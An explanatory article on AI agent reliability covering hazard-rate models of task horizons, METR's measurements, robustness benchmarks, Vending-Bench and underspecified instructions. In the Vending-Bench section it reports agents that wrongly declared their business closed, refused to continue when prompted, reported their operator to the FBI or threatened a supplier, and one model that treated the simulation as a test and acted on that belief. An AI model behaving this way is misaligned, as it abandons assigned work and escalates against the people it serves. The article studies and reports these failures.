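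### Half-lives and hazard rates

Without a measurement, anybody who wants a 99% horizon has to extend a curve beyond the data, and the answer depends on the curve.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a very simple one in 2025. He borrowed the idea of a hazard rate from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with deaths and breakdowns. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next unit of task length, given no failure so far. Ord suggested that it stays constant through a task, as it does for a radioactive atom. The agent then has a half-life equal to its 50% horizon, and its chance of success is:

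p = 0.5^(t/h)

An agent with a 10-hour horizon would succeed on half of 10-hour tasks, a quarter of 20-hour tasks and an eighth of 30-hour tasks, because it would have about a 6.7% risk of failing in each hour. To succeed 99% of the time, it would need tasks of about 9 minutes (solving 0.5^(t/10) = 0.99 for t in hours).

Ord gave this model up in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible one to METR's results. Hamilton used the Weibull distribution, which engineers use for parts that wear out:

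p = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

The scale λ stretches or shrinks the whole curve, and the shape k determines how the hazard changes over time. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the model is the same as Ord's. If k is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for an ageing car. If k is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that gets through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord says he changed his mind because the extra parameter, k, came out significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would have proved little, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler one. Most values of k were around 0.6, which means the hazard at the tenth hour is about 40% of the hazard at the first.

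For an agent with a given horizon, a falling hazard means more success on long tasks and less on short ones than a constant hazard would. An agent with a 10-hour horizon fails half of its 10-hour tasks, so if fewer of those failures come late, more must come early. The table shows the effect for this agent. The last row uses METR's logistic curve with GPT-5's slope of 0.81 (statisticians call the curve log-logistic because it is logistic in the logarithm of time).

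| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3 h 13 min | 1 h 31 min | 9 min | 6% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1 h 31 min | 26 min | 31 s | 20% |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.81 | 1 h 50 min | 40 min | 2 min | 24% |

The Weibull and log-logistic curves give nearly the same 80% horizon, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of four. The gap can be wider when both curves are fitted freely to the same results. Ord gives a case in which the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic one.

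METR's data can't settle which curve is right, because the two diverge only where failures are rare. On two-minute tasks, the agent in the table would fail about 10 times in 1,000 under the log-logistic curve and about 22 times under the Weibull. Telling these rates apart with any confidence would take several hundred different tasks of that length, and METR has only 228 tasks in total, across all lengths. Extra runs of the same task add little, since most tasks come out the same way each time. A few broken tasks could also produce the whole difference. Hamilton found that the two curves fit about equally well in the middle of the range, where there is plenty of data, with the log-logistic slightly ahead. Ord leans slightly towards the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, but his main conclusion is that nobody knows the 99% horizon.

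The shape parameter, k, has also hardly changed as models have improved. Progress up to early 2026 came from changes in λ, which lower the hazard by the same proportion at all times. If k stays at 0.6, the 99% horizon will stay at about 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon, so an agent would need a 50% horizon of about 1,160 hours to complete one-hour tasks 99% of the time. If the hazard were constant, the agent would need a 50% horizon of about 69 hours.

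People have a lower k than agents, at about 0.37. Suppose a person and an agent both have a 10-hour horizon. The person would succeed on 31% of 40-hour tasks, compared with 20% for the agent, but on only 74% of one-hour tasks, compared with 84% for the agent. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, to have a k closer to a person's, because its 50% horizon was excellent and its 80% horizon only ordinary. He was puzzled to find that its k was much like that of other agents. He thinks the reason may be that the data for any one model is noisy.

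### What a falling hazard does not prove

The data does not establish that agents get steadier as they work, perhaps by finding and fixing their mistakes. METR records whether a run succeeded, and the analysts infer the hazard by comparing short tasks with long ones, not by observing when each run went wrong.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 40% risk of failure each hour and the other half carry a 1% risk. In the first hour, the average risk is 20.5%. After ten hours, almost every run on the hard tasks has failed and nearly all the remaining runs are on easy ones, so the average risk in the next hour is about 1.3%. The average risk falls even though the risk on each task stays the same. Most tasks near an agent's horizon are ones it always solves or always fails, so a mixture like this probably explains at least part of what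 Hamilton found.

### Chains of steps

The simplest explanation for failure on long tasks, and the one behind Ord's constant hazard, is that longer tasks have more steps at which an agent can fail. If each of n steps succeeds with probability q, and a single failure ruins the task, then the chance of success is qⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time.

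The same arithmetic makes small improvements in accuracy valuable. An agent with accuracy q per step has a 50% chance of successfully completing ln(0.5)/ln(q) steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 138 at 99.5% and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement that would barely change the score on a test of single questions can multiply the length of task that an agent completes.

Length alone may not fully explain why agents fail more often on longer tasks. METR picks tasks that can't easily be split into independent pieces. Its typical long task is like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Such a task is difficult as well as long, unlike a long chain of easy steps. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI from the pattern of successes and failures across models. They found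 that difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. If length alone caused the failures, a task fifteen times as long should have been much harder.

To study the effect of task length separately from difficulty, researchers need a task in which every step is equally easy. Sinha and colleagues (2025) used a running sum in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave a model a dictionary that paired words with numbers. At each turn they named some of the words, and the model had to look up the numbers and add them to the total. The model needed no plan and no outside knowledge, so any failure was a failure to carry out simple instructions.

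Even so, models that were almost perfect on the first turn got worse over later turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, even when compared with smaller models that did just as well on the first. The chain model also predicts more and more wrong totals, but it assumes that the risk of error at each step stays the same, whereas here it rose.

Sinha and colleagues suspected that a model's earlier mistakes made it more likely to make new ones. A model's input includes its earlier answers each time it runs, and it has learned to continue text in the way the text began. To test the idea, they filled the earlier turns with a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at a later turn. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start because the prompt was longer. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, and making the model bigger didn't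 remove this effect.

Models that reasoned step by step before each answer did not become less accurate when their history contained errors. They could also carry out far more steps in one turn, with GPT-5 completing more than 1,000 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. Nearly all leading agents now reason this way, so the effect of past errors is better evidence about why earlier agents such as AutoGPT spiralled than about why a late-2026 agent fails on a 40-hour project. The effect would also push k above 1, but every model in Hamilton's analysis had a k below 1. Either the effect is weak in METR's agents, or differences between tasks hide it.

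### Different mistakes each time

*The Hot Mess of AI*, by Hägele and colleagues (2026), examines what kind of errors models make as they work for longer. It splits error into bias, which repeats across runs, and variance, which changes from run to run. An agent that always books Sunday when the traveller asks for Saturday has a biased error, while five attempts that end in five different wrong flights show variance. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance, so it ranges from 0 for an agent that always makes the same mistake to 1 for an agent whose mistakes have no pattern.

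Hägele and colleagues measured how incoherent models' errors were on science questions, programming tasks and tests of safe behaviour. The longer the models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their errors were. Models work longest on the hardest questions, so to check whether difficulty explained the pattern, the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. They found more incoherence in the long ones. This is still a correlation, and a model may produce a long answer because its reasoning has already gone wrong. Larger models were more coherent on easy questions, but on hard ones size brought little improvement or made coherence worse.

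If errors on long runs mostly come from variance, averaging over several attempts should remove many of them, and Hägele and colleagues found that it did. Like retrying, averaging works better for answers than for irreversible actions.

### A million steps without an error

The MAKER project took voting to an extreme. Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it to solve the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. An agent that makes even one mistake per 500 moves has practically no chance of reaching the end in a single run.

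MAKER didn't ask for a better model. It used GPT-4.1 mini, which was small and cheap even then, and changed the way the work was organised:

1. The software split the puzzle into single moves. Each call to the model received the current position, the last move and the strategy, and had to produce one move. It saw none of the earlier history, so earlier errors could not influence it.
2. The software asked for the same move repeatedly until one answer was a fixed number of votes ahead of every other.
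3. It threw away any answer that was unusually long or in the wrong format, since those were signs of a confused model.

Most of the reliability comes from the voting. If the model is right with probability q, and all its wrong votes go to the same wrong move, the chance that the right move is the first to lead by v votes is 1 / (1 + ((1 − q)/q)^v). If q is 0.998, or one error in 500, and the required lead is two votes, a wrong move wins about four times in a million, and the chance of a perfect run over a million moves is only about 1.5%. With a lead of three, a wrong move wins about eight times in a billion, and the chance of a perfect run rises to about 99%. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three and completed the puzzle without an error.

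So an agent can complete a long task even when each step has some chance of error. But the Towers of Hanoi is unusually well suited to this method. The researchers knew the strategy and supplied it, each move was a separate small problem, and the position after each move contained everything the next call needed. Few tasks can be divided so neatly. In METR's debugging example, most of the work is finding out what the steps are. Voting also helps only with errors that vary. If the airline's search tool returns 07/03 and the model always reads it as 3 July, every vote goes to the wrong date, and requiring a bigger lead does not correct the mistake.

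### METR's November 2026 update

Since May 2026, METR has warned on its time horizons page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, because too few of its tasks are long enough to test the best agents. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's new results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They added tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones, and found some abilities still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In January, METR had estimated that time horizons were doubling every 131 days for models released since 2023.

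If the January pace continues, agents starting from a 10-hour horizon would reach 99% success on one-hour tasks after about a year under a constant-hazard curve, but after about two and a half years under a Weibull curve with k = 0.6.

That pace applies to tasks that a program can grade automatically. The November update also included work that calls for judgment, where success is hard to define or slow to confirm. Newsroom America describes two examples. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

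According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the test designs useful, but METR also rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Both can be true if the bar is lower than real usefulness. The models have improved, but from a low start. Matt Putz of METR expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

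One likely reason for the gap is that developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and a program rewards the successful attempts. This suits coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer at once. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. An agent on a long project has to make many such choices, and no failed test shows when one is wrong. The chain model and the Weibull curve both leave out this difference, since they treat an hour of any kind of work the same.

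### How firm are the horizons?

METR showed in a March 2026 note how much its figures depend on choices in the analysis. It changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the agent passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made the agent's results strictly better, but its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so the few real ones force a shallower slope, which stretches the curve out at the long end. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, which also nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

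Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR considers the choice of tasks an even bigger source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. When it moved to the larger set of tasks in January, its estimate of GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, raised a different problem in October: equal steps on METR's chart don't represent equal progress, though readers naturally assume they do. The chart gives each tenfold increase in the horizon the same space, but tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so a model that improves slightly can jump from the bottom of that range to the top. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relation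 between difficulty and the logarithm of time with a flexible curve shared by all models. The curve predicted results on unseen tasks better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures.

The correction matters most for older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and it doesn't change the overall trend. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into human time, the points lay almost exactly on METR's trend. METR's chart may therefore be a good measure of ability at software tasks but a less accurate measure of hours. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty may not keep rising steadily with length on tasks longer than 30 hours, where their data ends. If difficulty levelled off again among those longer tasks, progress would look faster than it was.

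*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a late-November blog post by ErnestScribbler (2026), examined the human completion times that METR uses to calculate time horizons. METR treats each time as exact, though some rest on one or two people and the calculation ignores everybody who tried and failed. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, presumably because a task that defeats several people is harder than the successful attempts suggest. METR's March note had found a bias in the opposite direction. The longest times in a noisy set are likely to be overestimates, and correcting for that might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

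The doubling time is much more robust than the horizons. It changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, because an error that affects all tasks alike shifts every model's horizon by the same proportion and doesn't change the growth rate. But an error that grows with task length would distort the trend. For example, if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, those tasks would look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data and has asked METR for it.

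A steady doubling time on METR's tasks may still be a poor guide to other work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolated horizons with figures from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap may come from the extrapolation, which estimates horizons from models' scores on other benchmarks. But METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

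## How do agents cope with unusual inputs, rewordings and broken tools?

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and working tools, but an airline's agent has to deal with passengers who type in fragments, search services that go down and suppliers who answer late. Several research groups have tried to measure how much these problems matter, mostly by adding them to ordinary tests.

### Four kinds of edge case

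An edge case is a situation that a system rarely meets and that its developers may not have planned for. For an agent that handles flights, it could be any of these:

- An odd but valid request. A cellist wants to buy a second seat for her cello. The airline allows this, but the booking tool requires a date of birth for every passenger.
- A reworded request. "Move my Friday flight home to Saturday morning" arrives as "cant do fri anymore, sat am instead?"
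- A tool or web page that fails or changes. The flight search returns an error, or the airline renames the field that holds the departure time.
- An event that the agent misreads. The airline promises a refund on Tuesday. The agent checks the account at eight on Tuesday morning, finds no money and reports that the airline has refused to pay.

Most of the evidence concerns rewordings and faulty tools, because researchers can generate both automatically from existing tasks. The cello booking has its own goal, so someone has to write the task and its correct outcome by hand. Misreadings are hard to produce deliberately because they depend on how the agent interprets an event. They tend to appear in long simulations.

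### How to build a fair test

A perturbation test such as *AgentPerturb* is fair only if the altered task has the same goal and the agent can still achieve it.

One way to keep the goal fixed is to judge the agent only by the final state of the system, ignoring what it says and the steps it takes. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) treats two requests as equivalent if they should lead to the same final state. An agent asked to book a "Review" meeting at 09:00 on 1 January passes if the calendar then shows that meeting, however the request phrased the date.

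When a task is changed, the program that checks the answers often has to change too. In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, a study of coding agents, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) renamed variables and functions throughout the software under repair. They also converted the reference solutions to the new names, because otherwise a correct repair would have failed.

The test equipment can cause failures too. In *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) put a program between the agents and the internet that could delay or replace web pages. They first ran the agents through it with no faults switched on, and success rates stayed about the same.

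Checking that a reworded request still means the same thing is harder than it looks. If a language model paraphrases a request ten times in a row, "Saturday morning" might become "the weekend", which changes the request. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on careful design to preserve meaning and that it is difficult to verify whether they succeeded.

For *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took types of disturbance from logs of real conversations between users and agents. They used a language model to generate the disturbances, and repeatedly revised its instructions to disrupt a strong reference agent as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. The final instructions were the same for every agent tested, so the comparison between agents is fair. But the drops in success are closer to what would be expected in unusually difficult conditions than in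 average ones.

### Comparing results and routes

Raj and colleagues offer a way to score consistency across equivalent requests. The agent attempts the original task and n altered versions, which gives results y₀ to yₙ. A function k scores the similarity of any two results from 0 to 1, and the consistency score is the average over all pairs:

U = (sum of k(yᵢ, yⱼ) over all pairs) / (number of pairs)

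In the simplest version, k is 1 if both attempts pass or both fail, and 0 otherwise. Suppose an agent receives the traveller's request in five wordings and succeeds with four. Six of the ten pairs agree, so U is 0.6. Raj and colleagues average U over all the tasks and estimate the uncertainty from how much U varies between tasks.

They then test whether the true score could be 1, which would mean perfect consistency. This test reveals little, because a single mismatch rules out perfect consistency. A developer would rather know whether rewording a request causes more variation than running the same request twice.

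Their test of trajectories, the sequences of actions that an agent takes, does answer that question. It needs several runs of the original task and several of an altered version:

D = (average similarity among original runs) + (average similarity among altered runs) − 2 × (average similarity between an original and an altered run)

If the alteration makes no difference, D is about zero, even for an erratic agent. If such an agent's average similarity is only 0.4 in all three comparisons, D is 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.8 = 0, because its routes vary for reasons other than the wording. If similarity is 0.8 within each group and 0.5 between them, D is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1.0 = 0.6, which means the alteration has changed how the agent works.

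Like the Princeton group, Raj and colleagues scored the mix of actions separately from their order. They tested GPT-5-mini in Codex, and Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in the OpenHands scaffold. The tasks were 500 software repairs, 64 data-processing jobs and 500 function-calling exercises.

Rewording the instructions did limited harm, with output consistency mostly between 0.75 and 0.90. Changing the agent's environment did more. In one such change, the agent had to fetch the description of a software bug from an issue tracker instead of reading it in the prompt. Kimi K2's success rate fell to 25%, though with a large margin of error. Both Kimi K2 and GPT-5-mini still used much the same tools as before, but in a different order. For Kimi K2, similarity to its earlier behavior was 0.93 out of 1 for the mix of actions and 0.55 for their order. For GPT-5-mini, the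 scores were 0.97 and 0.58.

The worst result came from a change of format. Kimi K2's success rate dropped to 0.1% when the function-calling exercises asked for answers in XML instead of JSON (both common data formats). Its calls had missing brackets and mismatched tags, so the software could not read them. The same calls worked in JSON, so Kimi K2 could evidently choose the right functions. Raj and colleagues attribute the failure to training that favoured JSON. A developer could avoid it by keeping to JSON, whereas a weakness in planning would be much harder to work around.

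### What does the most damage?

Kara and colleagues tested web agents based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so their success rates are out of date, but the design is still instructive. They injected two kinds of errors into three existing benchmarks. Network errors delayed a page by ten seconds and then showed an error message, while server errors returned the standard code for an internal fault. A person would refresh the page, so in a further set of runs the researchers added an instruction to do that.

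| Benchmark | Tasks | No fault | Server error | Network error | Network error, told to refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 660 | 12.4% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 7.1% |
| REAL | 112 | 17.0% | 7.1% | 4.5% | 3.6% |
| WebVoyager | 643 | 42.0% | 30.0% | 2.0% | 41.0% |

On WebArena, agents that met a network error usually declared the task impossible after about three steps, compared with 13 on a normal run. On WebVoyager, they worked for longer than usual and still failed. A short piece of advice nearly removed the problem on WebVoyager, which suggests that the agent could have recovered without it but didn't. On REAL, the same advice tripled the number of steps without improving success. WebVoyager's scaffold had the agent go to Google whenever it met an error, which probably explains why server errors hurt it so little.

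Gupta ran a smaller test with Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on 20 tasks, including flight bookings and customer support. Rewordings, irrelevant details and corrections partway through cut Gemini's success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%. Gupta also ranked the types of tool fault and found that rate limits, where a service temporarily refuses further requests, did the most harm. Agents sometimes abandoned the task instead of waiting. The evidence for this ranking is weak because agents succeeded in 75 of 80 runs with rate limits and 79 of 80 with timeouts, a difference that could easily be chance.

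In the much larger *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang and colleagues tested 24 models, with four attempts at each task. Their awkward users contradicted themselves, wandered off topic or added irrelevant details. Their faulty tools crashed, returned partial data or gave wrong information. On τ²-bench, a successor to the airline and shop tests of τ-bench, average success fell from 64% to 56% with awkward users and to 42% with faulty tools.

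Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can often repair a garbled request from its general knowledge of what people want, but can't use that knowledge to work out whether a seat is free. Complete tool failures did the most damage, and contradictory instructions were the most harmful user problem. Disturbances in the middle of a task hurt more than those at the start or end. The researchers suspect that by mid-task an agent has settled on a view of the situation and quickly accepts new information as reliable.

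Whether faulty tools hurt agents more than awkward users do depends on the benchmark, however. The two had nearly the same effect on VitaBench, a set of tasks modelled on everyday services such as deliveries. Average success fell from 41% to 32% with faulty tools and to 33% with awkward users.

In the Princeton study, by contrast, rewordings did more harm than broken tools. Its tool faults were mostly brief errors that went away on a retry, whereas those in *AgentNoiseBench* included false information and were designed to do damage. So there is probably no general answer to whether wording or tools matter more. A tool that fails briefly and reports an error is a fairly mild problem for an agent, but one that stays down or returns plausible but wrong results is a serious problem.

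### Do newer models hold up better?

Wang and colleagues tested old and new models under the same conditions. The table shows how much each model kept of its normal success rate on τ²-bench. All the models except GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 reasoned step by step.

| Model | Released | Normal success | Share kept, awkward users | Share kept, faulty tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 53% | 87% | 53% |
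| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 56% | 89% | 54% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 70% | 97% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 69% | 84% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 73% | 89% | 78% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 81% | 89% | 75% |

The later models handled faulty tools better, but they were not noticeably better with awkward users. The trend has exceptions, since o3 did better than models released months after it, and differences of a few points may be noise.

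Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability and robustness are not closely related. In the trajectories they examined, reasoning models often treated a false detail as a clue and built an elaborate explanation around it. On τ²-bench with faulty tools, however, most of the models they tested with and without step-by-step reasoning kept a larger share of their success when it was on.

None of these stress tests includes a model from the second half of 2026. The closest evidence on rewording is Google DeepMind's exam of short questions, which GPT-6.2 Astra answered very consistently. The exam involved no tools, so the result doesn't show how the model would handle a search service that returns the wrong date.

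### The shopkeepers who misread a delivery

Researchers choose what goes wrong in the stress tests, but *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) showed that an agent can also fail badly when nothing has gone wrong. Backlund and Petersson, the two founders of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had models run a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day for its location. It found wholesalers through a search engine, ordered stock by email and set prices, while a second agent filled the machine on its instructions. GPT-4o wrote the suppliers' replies. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages, and most runs used about 25 million tokens.

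No single step was difficult. A person with no preparation played for five hours and ended with cash and stock worth $844. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model, averaged $2,218, but its worst run sold nothing and ended at $476. Every model had runs that broke down, and the same event was usually behind it:

1. A supplier confirmed an order by email and gave an expected delivery date.
2. On the morning of that date, the agent assumed that the goods had arrived and told the second agent to put them in the machine.
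3. The delivery was due later in the day, so the second agent reported that the items weren't there.
4. The agent took this as a sign of some bigger problem and set about solving that instead.

In the shortest Claude 3.5 Sonnet run, the agent only needed to wait a few hours, but it searched for a support team that didn't exist and then announced that it had closed the business. When the $2 daily charge continued, the agent reported it to the FBI as a cybercrime. When the software prompted it to continue, it replied that the business was dead. For about 1,300 messages, an agent based on o3-mini described its tool calls in ordinary sentences instead of making them. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the storeroom only once, before its goods arrived, and then accused the supplier of keeping its money. It emailed the supplier every day, cutting its deadline for a refund from 30 days to one second.

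These agents had many chances to recover. The inventory tool still worked, and a single check would have shown that the stock was there. But they rarely rechecked the assumption that had caused the trouble, and used each new message to deal with the consequences of the previous one.

One agent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did recover after declaring its business a failure and doing nothing useful for hundreds of messages. It began to write about itself in the third person, as a character in a story. In the story, the character reread a delivery email that had been available all along and noticed that it was dated after the failed attempt to fill the machine. The agent then restocked and made some sales.

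Backlund and Petersson checked whether the models broke down because they had too much to read. The software showed each model only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, far below the 100,000 to 2 million they could accept. If a growing history were the cause, sales should have stopped while this memory was filling up. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's memory was full on day 51 and its sales stopped on day 102. Claude 3.5 Haiku's sales stopped on day 8, before its memory filled on day 32. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.17.

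That is a correlation between averages, so it does not rule out that a full memory contributes to some breakdowns. Old messages drop out once the memory is full, and Sonnet's later failures could still involve something it had lost. Haiku's early failures came before its memory filled, so a full memory is not necessary for a breakdown.

### Vending-Bench 2

Agents now handle this kind of business much better, even though the test has become harder. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, suppliers may overcharge, swap the goods or go out of business. Deliveries can be late, and customers can demand refunds at any time. The agent also has better tools for notes and reminders. It runs the business for a simulated year and is scored on its final bank balance.

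GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 over five runs, with a reported margin of $1,074 either way. If even one run had ended near zero, the margin would have been several times as large, so none of them can have collapsed as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did. According to Andon Labs, the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, without the decline that the 2025 models showed.

Newer models don't always earn more. In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5, which was less than the older Opus 5's $11,182. By mid-November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484 and Claude Fable 5.2 was twelfth with $9,628, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026).

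Fable 5.2 misread events in a new way. It recognised the simulation, recalled details of the paper describing it, and assumed that a supplier's bankruptcy and customers' complaints were parts of a test. This was partly correct, since Andon Labs does plan for such events. The agent placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly, paying about 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks the agent's caution only partly explains its low score. Fable 5.2 still finished the year with about 19 times its starting money, so its mistakes only reduced its profit, whereas a similar misreading in 2025 could end the business.

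Its suspicion also makes the score harder to interpret. An agent that believes its customers are invented may treat them differently from real ones, so the balance could reflect its guesses about the test as well as its skill at running a shop.

### Why rare failures are hard to measure

Five runs without a collapse are encouraging, but they prove less than they seem to. Suppose an agent has the same chance p of failing on every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce such a clean record 5% of the time is the solution to:

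(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n trials with no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000, a developer therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 if one trial fails. With only five trials, the approximation is poor, and the exact formula gives an upper limit of 45%. GPT-6 Astra's five good years of running a shop are thus compatible with collapsing in almost half of all runs, though other evidence may make that unlikely. A typical run in the original *Vending-Bench* used 25 million tokens, so 3,000 such runs would use 75 billion.

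Gupta estimates that measuring rare failures precisely may take more than 10,000 runs, compared with the 1,280 in *ReliabilityBench*. Repeating the same few tasks doesn't solve this, because running 30 flight-change tasks 100 times each does not produce 3,000 independent trials.

Random sampling also misses unusual requests. If one booking in 10,000 includes a cello, a random sample of 3,000 bookings has a 74% chance of containing none. The airline could instead write 300 different cello bookings and test the agent on those. If all of them succeeded, it could estimate that the failure rate for cello bookings is below about 1%, or at most one failed cello booking per million bookings overall. The airline would need to think of testing cellos and know how often cellists book.

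## What do agents do when an instruction leaves something out?

Underspecification occurs when an instruction leaves out information the agent needs to do what the user wants. It can cause an agent to fail even when every tool works and every input is in the expected format. It differs from the problem of a fully stated goal that an agent can satisfy without achieving its purpose.

When an instruction leaves something out, an agent can guess, ask or stop. If the traveller hasn't said which Saturday flight she prefers, the agent can book the 6:15, ask her to choose, or book nothing and tell her why.

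### When is a question worth asking?

A question pays for itself when:

(chance of a wrong guess) × (cost of the error) > cost of the question

Suppose an agent is about to start a run that costs $30, there is a 10% chance that its guess will be wrong and waste the whole run, and a question would take up $1 of the user's time. Guessing loses 0.10 × $30 = $3 on average, so asking saves $2. The agent should ask unless the chance of a wrong guess is below 1 in 30. If the run cost $5, guessing would lose 50 cents on average, so the agent should guess.

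This assumes that the question removes the risk. If only some questions get a useful answer, the expected saving shrinks in proportion. The question about the $30 run is still worth asking if half of them do, because the expected saving is $1.50, but not if only a quarter do, because the saving falls to 75 cents.

Stopping makes sense when nobody is available to answer and a mistake would be worse than doing nothing. Suppose a correct flight change is worth $50 to the traveller, a wrong one costs her $300, and the agent has a 20% chance of choosing wrongly. Going ahead has an expected gain of 0.8 × $50 = $40 and an expected loss of 0.2 × $300 = $60, so the agent should wait.

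The chance of a wrong guess is the hardest number to estimate. Agents are poor at telling which of their finished results are wrong, and they may be no better at spotting their wrong assumptions. Asking a question also has drawbacks beyond the minute it takes to answer. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) counts the interruption, the delay while the agent waits, and the user's loss of trust in an agent that asks too much.

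### Removing information on purpose

Pu and colleagues, who work at the data company Scale AI, built a test by taking well-specified tasks and deleting parts of the instructions. They used three existing benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, where agents choose among many tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work; and SWE-Bench Pro. They sort the missing information into four kinds:

- Goal: what to produce. "Write the summary" doesn't specify a length or a reader.
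- Constraint: the rules and limits. "Book a reasonable flight" gives no budget.
- Input: where to find the data. "Use the latest dataset" doesn't identify the file.
- Context: background knowledge. "Send the report to the team" assumes that the agent knows which team.

The researchers created each variant in three steps.

1. A language model picked out pieces of the instruction that could be removed. It scored each piece for how badly a wrong value would damage the task and how easily an agent could guess the right one.
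2. The model deleted one or two important, hard-to-guess pieces and tidied up the sentence.
3. Agents attempted the shortened task three times, and the researchers classified it by the results.

The third step matters because a deletion may do no harm. One payroll task told the agent to calculate each employee's total earnings and create a spreadsheet with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings". The variant omitted the instruction to calculate earnings, but an agent might well infer it from the column heading.

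Of the 285 variants in the final test, 121 are "outcome-critical", meaning every attempt failed. Another 94 are "divergent", meaning some attempts succeeded and the end results differed. The other 70 are "benign", meaning the agents filled the gap correctly every time. The researchers discarded variants that had become different but valid tasks. For example, if "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", an agent that lists everyone has followed the new instruction.

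Three attempts are few for judging whether a task requires the missing information. An agent with a 30% chance of success fails three times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the outcome-critical variants may be solvable without that information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the outcome-critical software repairs without asking any questions.

### What happened when agents could ask

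The agents then attempted the variants with and without a tool for asking a simulated user questions. The table shows each model's pass@3 on MCP-Atlas (the share of tasks with at least one success in three attempts). All the models are from late 2025.

| Model | Full instruction | Part removed | Part removed, agent can ask | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
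| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
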